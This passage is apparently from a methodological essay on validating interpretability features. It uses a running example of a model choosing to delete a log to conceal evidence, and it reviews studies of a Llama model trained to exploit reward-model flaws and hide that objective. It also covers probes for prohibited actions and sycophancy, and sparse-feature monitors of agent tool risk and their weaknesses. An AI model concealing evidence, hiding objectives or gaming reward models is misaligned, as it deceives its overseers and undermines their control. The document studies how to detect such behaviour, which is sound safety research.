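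The best AUROC for telling permitted from prohibited actions was 0.875 for Qwen3-32B, 0.840 for Gemma3-27B and 0.756 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. This is fairly strong evidence that the information carries over to new situations and new wording. The researchers call these values descriptive maxima because each comes from whichever of the model's 41 to 65 layers did best on the held-out scenarios. New families would probably give lower values.

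A separate diagnostic in the same study didn't split by family and gave AUROC values between 0.997 and 1.000. The contrast suggests that family resemblance inflates results, but the diagnostic used different scenarios and layers, so the gap doesn't show by how much. The probes also used raw activations, not sparse autoencoder features, and predicted what the policy allows, not what the model prefers to do.

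*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* uses a weaker split, dividing the prompts within each of its seven domains. A language model generated all the requests. Each tested model then followed contrasting instructions to write a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same request. Pairing the answers removes confounds from the request, such as its topic, but not those from the instructions or the wording of the answers.

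The researchers used the held-out prompts to check whether steering with the selected feature changes the model's answers to new prompts, and the split is adequate for that. It would be a much weaker test of a correlation than Chen and colleagues' design, because every held-out prompt comes from a domain and a generator already represented in the discovery data.

### Rewriting the prompts

Rewriting the prompts is a direct test of whether a feature depends on wording. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 21% to 37% of the rewritten AdvBench and HarmBench requests as benign. When GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned how malicious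 requests are usually phrased.

Ma and colleagues then used a language model to look for counterexamples for the features that inserted tokens had failed to activate. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated these features, and it paraphrased reasoning texts so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the features. No feature passed all the tests. This standard is strict, because a determined search can find exceptions to almost any pattern, and a feature with some exceptions may still correlate well with behaviour on average.

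In the log example, the researcher could rewrite each held-out prompt twice. One rewrite changes the words but keeps the situation, and the other keeps most of the words but adds that a backup of the log exists. If the feature tracks the choice, its activation should change when the log odds of the choice change and stay roughly constant when the log odds stay constant. Correlating the change in activation with the change in log odds cancels everything that the two versions share. Several people or models should write the versions, because a single writer's habits can become a new confound.

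### Data from another source

Rewritten prompts still reflect one researcher's ideas about what an unsafe choice looks like. A dataset that other people made, with their own situations and templates, is a harder test. Fomin trained probes on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912, and across four models the drop was 8 to 16.5 points. AUROC on the official test sets of the same datasets had been 0.997, so an ordinary held-out test did not reveal the problem.

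Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Fomin pooled the predictions of many separately trained probes, whose scores may not share a scale, and reports that the best threshold varied widely among them. The accuracies on individual datasets also depend on a threshold, but some of the failures are severe. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the probe caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

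Fomin also measured how much each feature depends on a particular dataset, by comparing its weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset:

$$\text{coefficient retention}_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight from 0.8 to 0.2, the coefficient retention is at most 0.25. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention of 0.5 or below for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share for Llama-3.1-8B rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the drop in AUROC, because removing the 14 found in Llama-3.1-8B changed it by only 0.1 points.

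Single features can also be unreliable on new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best ones were about 80% accurate on data like those used to find them, but results on other datasets varied greatly, and only a few of the top features did well. A researcher who tests 50 features on independent data should therefore expect many that passed on prompts from the original source to fail.

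### Changing the model

A researcher can also keep the text fixed and change the model. If a feature separates unsafe from safe examples equally well in a model that lacks the unsafe behaviour, the feature is probably responding to the text. The comparison works best between a model and its fine-tuned version, because the same autoencoder can encode both. Feature numbers don't match across separate autoencoders, so the researcher would have to repeat the search.

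An independent researcher studied concealment in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic and collaborators had trained and released. They had trained it to exploit flaws in a reward model and hide this objective. The researcher used 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, with one response in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing it. The researcher averaged the layer-50 activations over each response, encoded the average with a public autoencoder of 65,536 features, and compared the two groups with t-tests. The study reports that 43 features passed a Bonferroni correction. That count needs some caution because one of the five features it lists as passing has a p-value of 4.5 in a million, above the cut-off of 0.76 in a million.

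The signal replicated across separate releases of the dataset when the researcher measured only the assistant's responses, but disappeared when the researcher averaged over the full conversation. The researcher concludes that the concealment signal is local to the response, but dilution would have the same effect, because the prompt is identical in both versions and averaging over it shrinks the difference. The concealing answers in the different releases may also share a writing style. One of the 43 features responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to opening praise for the question.

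The table gives the difference in average activation between concealing and confessing responses for four features. Feature 57634 did not pass the Bonferroni correction, but the researcher includes it because it replicated.

| Feature | Model trained to conceal | Original Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

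The original Llama has no objective to conceal, so differences in its feature activations must come from the text. These account for about half of the trained model's difference for feature 53054 and suggest that feature 57634 has little to do with concealment training. Feature 33404 is the best candidate for a link to that training, because its activation differs between the same texts only in the trained model. However, the published code gives the model finished responses without the prompts, so the model is reading a response that conceals something rather than choosing to conceal. The text pairs also appear to come from the model's training data, in which case the feature could be responding to familiar text.

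## What a surviving correlation says about the model's representations

A feature can pass a test on new scenario families, on rewritten prompts and even across two models, and researchers can still disagree about what it represents. Take feature P from the invented test report, which had a held-out correlation of 0.31 with the log odds, and say that an automatic label calls it "concealing evidence". Someone who reports this result may be making any of four claims:

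1. The activations contain information that predicts whether the model will delete the log.
2. Feature P carries that information.
3. Feature P means "concealing evidence".
4. The model uses feature P to make the choice.

Whether the label for feature P is right is a separate question from whether the model uses P to make its choice. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the same distinctions for sentiment, where a feature may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or play a part in how the model classifies it. Only experiments that change the feature can establish that the model uses it. Each of the other claims can follow from a correlation, but only with extra premises that need their own tests.

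### Information in the activations

A researcher can conclude that the activations contain information about the choice only if the correlation recurs on similar prompts, which the held-out test checks. The correlation also shouldn't come from recognising particular scenario families. To support a claim about the model, the activations should make the choice easier to predict than the text alone does.

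John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's success comes from memorising. They trained probes to read grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. No rule of language connects such labels, so a probe can predict them only by learning which word has which label. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

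$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its high accuracy is only weak evidence that the activations encode grammar.

In the log example, scenario families can take the place of words. The researcher draws one random number per family, assigns it to every prompt in that family in place of the prompt's log odds, and retrains the probe. If the held-out correlation is 0.70 with the real log odds and 0.60 with the random numbers, recognising families could account for most of the probe's success.

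A correlation with a single feature has little room to overfit because it fits only one slope, but searching thousands of features can turn up one that matches by chance. With 20 prompt families and 1,000 features whose activations are random but fixed within each family, the best correlation with random numbers assigned to the families would be about 0.7. It would be just as high on held-out prompts from the same families, but would average zero on new families. Rerunning the whole search on the random numbers shows how large this effect is in a given dataset.

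A language model computes its activations from the prompt, so they can't contain information that the prompt lacks, but they can make that information easier to extract. The researcher should therefore compare a simple predictor that uses the activations with an equally simple one that uses the text. Word counts are the simplest text predictor. Suppose they explain 40% of the variance in the log odds on held-out prompts, activations explain 55%, and the two together explain 58%. The activations then add 18 percentage points to what the word counts explain.

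A probe on another language model's activations for the same prompts is a stronger baseline. If it predicts the log odds equally well, the information is probably about the situation and not specific to the model making the choice. Another useful baseline is a probe on that model with random weights, since its activations still depend on the words in the prompt.

If a probe only matches a text baseline, it gives no evidence that the model represents more than the words themselves. The model may well still represent how serious an incident is, even though word counts can predict that too.

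### One feature or many

Feature P's correlation held up, so the feature carries some of the information. People who say a feature "carries" the information usually make the stronger claim that the information is concentrated there. Feature P's correlation of 0.31 explains 0.31² = 0.096, or about 10%, of the variance in the log odds. If a probe on the full activation vector explains 50%, feature P explains a fifth as much.

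Sparse probes measure how concentrated the information is in a few features. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained linear classifiers that could use only k neurons and varied k. The same method applied to features would use the best single feature first, then allow two, ten and a hundred. If one feature predicts the log odds nearly as well as a hundred, the information is concentrated. If the predictions keep improving as features are added, feature P is one of many that carry part of the information.

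The full activation vector is the other natural comparison, because a probe on it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, made this comparison for decisions about tool use. They computed a model's activations just before each step in recorded agent runs. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool, and another predicted whether a required tool call carried low, medium or high risk. They trained each probe once on raw activations and once on 200 to 2,000 selected sparse autoencoder features. They tested the probes on held-out steps and, without retraining, on BFCL, a separate benchmark for tool calls. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

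| Test | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, features | gpt-oss-20b, raw | gpt-oss-20b, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, held-out steps | 81.0 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| Risk level, held-out steps | 96.3 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| Tool needed, BFCL | 81.9 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 87.6 |
| Risk level, BFCL | 52.9 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 46.6 |

The raw probes won every held-out comparison. On BFCL, the features did better in one case out of four.

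The held-out risk results flatter both kinds of probe, because most tool calls are low-risk. For gpt-oss-20b, always answering "low" would have been right on 88.8% of the steps used to test the features, so their 90.3% is barely an improvement. The raw probe's test set was slightly different. There the constant answer would have scored 86.1%, against the probe's 94.0%. Macro-F1, which gives the three risk levels equal weight, also favours the raw probe, by 0.799 to 0.699. (The paper's headline table gives the features 0.64, but its published counts of right and wrong predictions work out to 0.699.)

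Some of the gap may come from how Tatsat and Shater computed the features. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens and then encoded the average, although sparse autoencoders are normally trained on single-token activations. Averaging first can erase a feature that fires strongly on one important token. For example, if a feature's value before the encoder's cut-off is 8 on one token and −1 on the other 31, the average is −0.72, which the encoder turns into zero. Encoding each token first and then averaging would give 0.25.

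The choice of baseline probe on raw activations matters too. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a study in which classifiers on sparse autoencoder features compared well with probes that read only the last token's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) also let the raw probes combine information from all the tokens using learned weights, and the features' apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the studies differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement. A fair comparison at least gives both probes the same tokens, labels and tuning.

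Tatsat and Shater accept that raw probes predict better, but still prefer sparse features for monitoring agents because a probe on features produces a ranked list of features, with their layers and labels, as well as a score. An auditor can examine that list when the monitor raises an alarm, whereas a raw probe only gives a score along a direction that nobody can interpret directly.

The features they found make this case less convincing. For gpt-oss-20b, the labels of the five top features for needing a tool include "mathematical expressions, numbers", "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements". An auditor would learn roughly what the text was about, but not why the step needed a tool. The top features for risk in Gemma concern passwords and logging in. These sound more relevant, but a search against the study's risk levels would find password features whether or not the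 model represents risk, because the researchers assigned those levels using keywords for tools, and the high-risk group contains only 21 tools, with names such as `modifypassword` and `forgotpassword`.

Still, labelled features have an advantage here, because the labels show that the probe may be detecting the topic. A raw probe with the same weakness would have had a higher score and given no hint of the problem. The researcher could look for the problem by reading the texts to which the raw probe gives the highest scores, but that extra step is easy to skip.

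Tatsat and Shater also set the top features to zero and reran the probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed four of the ten predictions for gpt-oss-20b, while removing 200 changed only one for Gemma. They point out that this tests the monitor, not the model's own decision. Ten steps is a small sample, but the Gemma result suggests that the information its probe uses is spread across many features.

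Random features are another baseline, because a large enough dictionary contains something that correlates with almost anything in the activations. Suppose one direction in a 4,096-dimensional activation space has a true correlation of 0.7 with the log odds. If the activations varied equally in all dimensions, the best of 65,536 random directions would have a correlation of only about 0.05. If nearly all the variation were in 100 dimensions, the best would reach about 0.3, the same as feature P. Since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, the researcher should run the same search on an untrained dictionary and compare the held-out results.

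### What the label claims

The correlation itself gives the label "concealing evidence" very little support, because a feature for urgency or for databases could correlate with the log odds just as strongly. Supporting the label takes separate evidence that it predicts when the feature is active on texts that weren't used to write it, that it does so better than rival labels, and that it holds for the kind of text in the study.

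Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's label. They count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it correctly predicts activation on unseen texts, including texts where the feature should not activate. For stronger support, they ask for counterexamples, hard negatives (texts that resemble the labelled concept but lack it), and evidence that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

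Hard negatives, texts that resemble the labeled concept but aren't examples of it, can show that a seemingly accurate label is wrong. In an invented test, feature P is labeled "concealing evidence" and is active on 90 of 100 new texts about concealing evidence and on 2 of 100 random texts. The label's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two sets) is 94%. The researcher then replaces the random texts with 100 in which someone deletes files for ordinary reasons, such as freeing disk space. The feature is active on 80 of these, so the balanced accuracy falls to 55%, barely better than guessing. "Deleting files" fits the evidence better, and with that label the feature's correlation with choosing to delete the log seems much less revealing.

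A researcher can revise a label that fails. The survey cites a 2025 paper by Ma and others, separate from the 2026 study of reasoning features, that uses counterexamples to revise descriptions. For feature P, the researcher would change the label to "deleting files", write new texts that this label should and shouldn't cover, and test again. The final round needs fresh texts, because the revised label will already fit the counterexamples used to revise it.

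Every test of this kind depends on what the feature's label is supposed to mean. If a writer replaces "delete" with "erase", a feature for the word "delete" should stop activating, but a feature for the act of deleting should stay active. If the feature stops activating, that is evidence that it represents the word rather than the act.

A label can also pass these tests without being specific to one feature. The survey describes checks for descriptive collision, in which one explanation fits several unrelated features equally well. If "actions on computer files" predicts the activity of 40 features and only feature P correlates with the log odds, the label leaves out whatever distinguishes P from the other 39.

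Automatic interpretability scores for a dictionary also don't show whether its features represent the concepts in their descriptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues report experiments in which sparse autoencoders for language models with random weights received aggregate scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. A network with random weights has learned nothing about evidence or concealment, but its features can still respond consistently enough to certain words to be described neatly.

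A feature's label may also be wrong for the study's prompts, because labels usually come from the passages where the feature activates most strongly. Feature P's activation might be 20 or more in those passages but only 1 to 4 on the study's prompts. A label that is accurate for the strong activations can be wrong for the weak ones, which produce the entire correlation in this example. The researcher can check this by sampling other passages where the activation is between 1 and 4 and testing the label on them.

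### The model's feature or the dictionary's

Even if its label is correct, feature P might exist only because of how the autoencoder was trained. An autoencoder with a different size, sparsity setting or random starting point could have divided the same activations into different features. Finding feature P therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the concept as one unit. These training choices also affect which features a search can find.

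Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features, which can lower each feature's correlation even though the model and its information are the same. Suppose 200 of 400 prompts involve concealment, and the log odds average +1 on those prompts and −1 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A feature with an activation of 1 on only the concealment prompts has a correlation of 0.71 with the log odds. If a larger dictionary replaces it with two features that cover 100 prompts each, both have a correlation of 0.41. With ten features that cover 20 prompts each, the correlations are only 0.16, and a threshold of 0.20 would reject them all. Adding up the ten activations restores the correlation of 0.71.

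Absorption splits features unevenly. The model's activations on a prompt about concealing lost customer records may contain one direction for concealment in general and another for customer records. The sparsity penalty favours a single feature whose decoder direction combines the two, so the general concealment feature stays inactive on these prompts. Its label won't show this gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

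Hedging has the opposite effect, because it mixes concepts that a dictionary has too few features to separate. For example, suppose every prompt mentions the system log, which adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, and half also mention that there is no backup, which adds (0, 1). A dictionary with one feature and no biases has to reconstruct both (1, 0) and (1, 1). If its decoder direction is (1, 0), the average squared error is 0.50. The best direction, about (0.85, 0.53), mixes the two concepts and lowers the error to 0.19.

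That feature activates at 0.85 when a prompt only mentions the log and at 1.38 when the backup is also missing. Someone reading its top passages would see logs in all of them and might label it "system logs". If the lack of a backup makes the model more willing to delete the log, the feature will correlate with the log odds. Anyone relying on the label would then attribute the correlation to the log, which is in every prompt and so can't explain why the log odds differ between prompts.

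The sparsity setting can distort features even when the dictionary is large enough. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when K was 20 but only 23.4% when K was 50. Another training method recovered all of them when its assumptions about feature frequencies covered the real ones, and 3.9% when they didn't. They treat these figures as evidence that recovery is sensitive to such choices, not as a ranking of methods for language models. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features that could be used to find the right setting.

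Training also starts from random weights, and two runs on the same activations can end with different features. To test feature P, the researcher trains a second autoencoder with another random seed and looks for the feature whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to P's. A value near 1 means P has a close counterpart, whereas 0.3 means the second autoencoder divided up the activations differently. The researcher should also repeat the search for correlations using the second autoencoder's features. If the newly selected features have different directions but jointly predict the held-out log odds just as well, the information is robust to the change of seed even though the individual features aren't.

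A feature that recurs in every run may still be an artefact, because absorption and hedging come from the training data and the loss, which stay the same when only the seed changes. Varying the size and sparsity of the dictionary is a better test for these problems. *Gemma Scope 2* includes autoencoders of different sizes, so researchers who use it can often make this comparison without training new ones.

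Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that look for subspaces or curved surfaces in the activations. If the seriousness of an incident follows a curve, several features may each cover part of it, and a linear correlation with any one of them will understate how well the activations represent seriousness.

### Neurons as the units

One way to avoid dictionary artefacts is to use the model's own neurons. Each MLP neuron computes one number and multiplies it by a fixed set of output weights. It is part of the model itself, unlike a sparse autoencoder feature, which a separate network learns from the model's activations. Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but that judgment came under dispute in 2026.

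Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They used this finding to build a gradient-based method for tracing which neurons contribute to a behaviour. If the finding generalises, a researcher could explain a choice with about as few neurons as features, without training a sparse autoencoder. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, note that earlier work suggested sparse autoencoders promote units with a single meaning but lacked a quantitative comparison.

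Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that has released sparse autoencoders, raised a broader challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He rejects the view, which he helped to establish, that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Researchers had taken as evidence a well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that pointed faces and car fronts share.

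He attributes most other apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think the combination was arbitrary. He also attributes some hard-to-interpret neurons to early network designs. He reports that later improvements in architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret.

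Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

These figures are much higher than those from 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work a meaningful contribution but notes that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The earlier figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one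 main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, much smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disputes that standard. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still seemed to him to mix meanings. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects both cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Both sides can therefore agree on what activates the neuron and still disagree about whether a shared shape makes it one concept.

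Nanda's second objection would remain even with better labels. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that, together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The same problem would arise in the log example if two neurons with harmless labels made the model delete the log only when both were active.

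MLP neurons are worth adding to the search. The researcher can score them against the log odds on the discovery data and test the best ones on the same held-out prompts as the features. If the neurons predict the log odds as well as the features do, the autoencoder hasn't improved the prediction, though its features may still be easier to label. Neurons have no reconstruction error and don't depend on an autoencoder's settings, but their correlations can come from the same confounds.

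Labels for neurons need the same tests, especially for weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and technologies of the period. If the study's prompts activate such a neuron only weakly, its correlation with the log odds may have nothing to do with the Titanic.

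## Why a correlation does not fix the effect of changing a feature

Suppose a feature's label is accurate, other dictionaries contain a close match, and its correlation with the log odds holds on new scenario families. A researcher still can't infer from this how changing the feature's activation would affect the log odds.

### Two models with identical data

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each have two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are equal on every natural prompt. Model A outputs 2·h₁ and model B outputs 2·h₂. On three prompts where the shared value of h₁ and h₂ is 1, 2 and 3 in turn, both models output 2, 4 and 6, so h₁ has a correlation of 1 with the output in each model.

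Setting h₁ to zero on the third prompt while leaving h₂ at 3 lowers model A's output from 6 to 0 but leaves model B's at 6. Held-out prompts can't distinguish the models, however many there are, because h₁ and h₂ are equal on those prompts too. The data don't determine even the direction of the effect. A model that computes 5·h₂ − 3·h₁ also outputs 2, 4 and 6, but setting h₁ to zero on the third prompt raises its output to 15.

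In the log example, h₁ could be feature P and h₂ another direction that always activates with it. A prompt that mentions a missing backup might activate both, although only h₂ affects the choice. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for refusals in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Activations in one layer may predict refusals accurately because a concept in an earlier layer influences both. The prediction shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that changing the layer would change refusals.

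Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so a large dataset can sometimes separate their effects. If the output is linear in h₁ and h₂ and their correlation is 0.99, a regression on both can estimate the effect of each. But the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the researcher would need about 50 times as many prompts for the same precision. It would be far easier to write prompts on which h₁ and h₂ differ, or to edit one of them directly.

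### Attribution

Guo and colleagues study this gap between correlation and intervention. They write H for the activations, F(H) for the model's output as a function of them, and Δ(H) for the edit that an intervention adds. The attribution of the edit is

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where ∇F(H) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation, and E is the average over prompts. In the log example, F would be the action log odds.

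Attribution depends on the edit as well as the feature. Suppose that moving along feature P's decoder direction raises the log odds at a rate of 0.3 per unit on one prompt and 0.1 per unit on another. Steering by one unit makes the same edit on both, so its attribution, averaged over the two prompts, is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Ablation removes whatever activation the feature has. If P's activation is 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, the attribution of ablation is (−2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1)/2 = −0.3.

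Computing the attributions takes one backward pass per prompt, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. One pass is enough for every feature in the layer, because each feature's attribution only requires multiplying its edit by the gradient.

### What observations leave open

An observational quantity is anything a researcher can compute from the activations and outputs on unedited prompts. Examples include correlations, rank tests, differences of class means and probe coefficients, even when computed on held-out data. Guo and colleagues prove that such quantities generally do not identify the attribution, meaning that the same observations are compatible with more than one attribution value.

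The proof starts with the directions in which natural activations differ:

$$V = \mathrm{span}\{x - x' : x, x' \in \mathrm{supp}(H)\}$$

Here supp(H) is the set of activation vectors that the prompts can produce. Take any vector ζ perpendicular to V and any natural activation x₁, and define a second output function:

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

On every natural prompt, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two functions agree. All observational quantities are therefore the same under both. The attribution changes, however:

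$$\alpha_\zeta(\Delta) = \alpha(\Delta) + \bar u^\top \zeta, \qquad \bar u = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)]$$

If the mean edit ū lies partly outside V, choosing ζ can give the attribution any value, positive or negative. In the two-variable example, V is the line along (1, 1). Adding −2(h₁ − h₂) to model A's output turns 2·h₁ into 2·h₂. This leaves every natural output unchanged but reduces the effect of editing h₁ to zero.

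The result requires three conditions. First, the mean edit must lie at least partly outside V. Second, the class of functions the researcher considers possible must include the true one, and adding a constant and a weighted sum of the activations to any function in the class must give another function in the class. Third, the functions must have continuous gradients and grow no faster than a polynomial, and the edits and gradients must have finite mean squares.

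The second condition is the easiest to dispute, because a language model is one particular function and its weights are known. Someone with access to the weights can rule out all the alternatives by computing the gradient. Guo and colleagues agree, and propose using gradients to supply the missing information. Their result limits what correlations can establish, but doesn't imply that the effect of an edit is unknowable.

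The first condition depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues compare only closely matched prompts, in groups of at most eleven, so V has at most ten dimensions. In each of the four models they studied, the part of the average steering edit outside V had a median of more than 99.9% of the edit's length. This figure mostly reflects the small size of the groups, since a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would have about 99.8% of its length outside a ten-dimensional V. Guo and colleagues note that a small V in the observed data doesn't imply a small V for all possible prompts.

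In the log example, 400 prompts read at one token each would give V at most 399 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction would have about 95% of its length outside V. Several thousand varied prompts could fill the space, but if the output is a nonlinear function of the activations, the data still might not determine its slope. For example, if a single activation takes only whole-number values, the functions x and x + sin(2πx) agree on every prompt, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. A trained network is unlikely to oscillate like this, although the data alone don't rule it out.

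The proof extends an argument from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020). There, a bank's loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third input. With a flat tax of 40%, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and anyone who inspects the gradient will conclude that the applicant's finances decide the outcome.

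This example also shows how attribution can mislead. The new gradient correctly gives the effect of changing income while holding taxes fixed, but no two real applicants differ in that way, and gender still matters more among them. Similarly, the attribution of feature P measures what an edit to P would do. If the edit produces activations that no prompt would, the attribution may do little to explain why the model deletes the log on natural prompts.

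### Why a probe's prediction can be wrong

A correlation has no units, so it doesn't predict how much an edit will change the output. Guo and colleagues get a prediction by fitting a linear probe, which estimates how much the output differs between prompts per unit of a feature's score. The score here is the component of the final token's activation vector along the feature's decoder direction. Multiplying the probe's coefficient by the average change that the edit makes to the score gives the probe-implied change, ρ(Δ). They prove that its difference from the attribution has exactly three parts:

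$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual, s, can arise when the output is curved. Suppose an activation x is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is x³. The outputs are also −1 and 1, so the probe fits a line with a slope of 1. The slope of x³ is 3 at both points, so the probe predicts a third of the attribution. The residual is zero if the output is linear or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction. Sparse feature activations don't follow such a distribution.

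The omitted-variable term, c, arises when the edit changes something other than what varies with the probe's score. In Model B, for example, the probe associates each unit of h₁ with a rise of 2 in the output, because h₂ rises at the same time, but editing h₁ alone has no effect. The term also covers edits at tokens that the probe doesn't read. If a feature is active on the word "wiped" in the middle of the prompt and never on the last token, a probe that reads only the last token predicts that ablating the feature will change nothing, however large the real effect.

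The edit–gradient covariance, e, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. Suppose x is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes x by 0 and −2, and the output's slopes at those points are 0 and 1, so the attribution is (0 − 2)/2 = −1. The probe's slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the probe predicts only −0.5. This term is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt.

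The table adds the actual average effect of each full edit.

| Output and edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³, add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2·h₂, add 1 to h₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x²/4, set x to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe correctly predicts the effect of the full ablation, while attribution predicts twice the actual effect. Attribution extends the slope at the starting point along the whole edit, but here the slope falls to zero as x does. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which prediction is better for a language model's features.

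### Four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. They used eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, continuing patterns from examples and doing simple arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. They expressed the effects in standard deviations of the correct answer's log probability within each task.

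Their main selection method, FDFI, scores each feature's importance for predicting the output while allowing for dependence between features. For the features it selected, the attribution of a one-unit steering edit was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's coefficient. Random error could make the coefficients too large, so the researchers simulated coefficients equal to the attributions plus noise. The typical ratio in these simulations was 7% to 23%, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap.

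They also selected the features with the largest probe coefficients and steered the models by small amounts in both directions. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and almost exactly the right size, while the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. This mainly confirms that the attribution was calculated correctly, since a gradient is accurate for any small enough step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

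Larger edits test the attribution better. When the researchers steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for 93% to 98% of combinations, depending on the model and selection method. When they steered by five times that amount, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of the combinations that FDFI selected.

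Ablating single features gave a similar result. The prediction from the prompt's own gradient had the same sign as the actual effect in 91% to 97% of cases, against 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe can score below the 50% expected from a coin toss because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe often predicts zero when the feature is inactive on the last token. Of the 756 combinations that FDFI had selected, 331 had both a probe prediction and an attribution above a small threshold, and the two signs agreed in 217 of these (66%).

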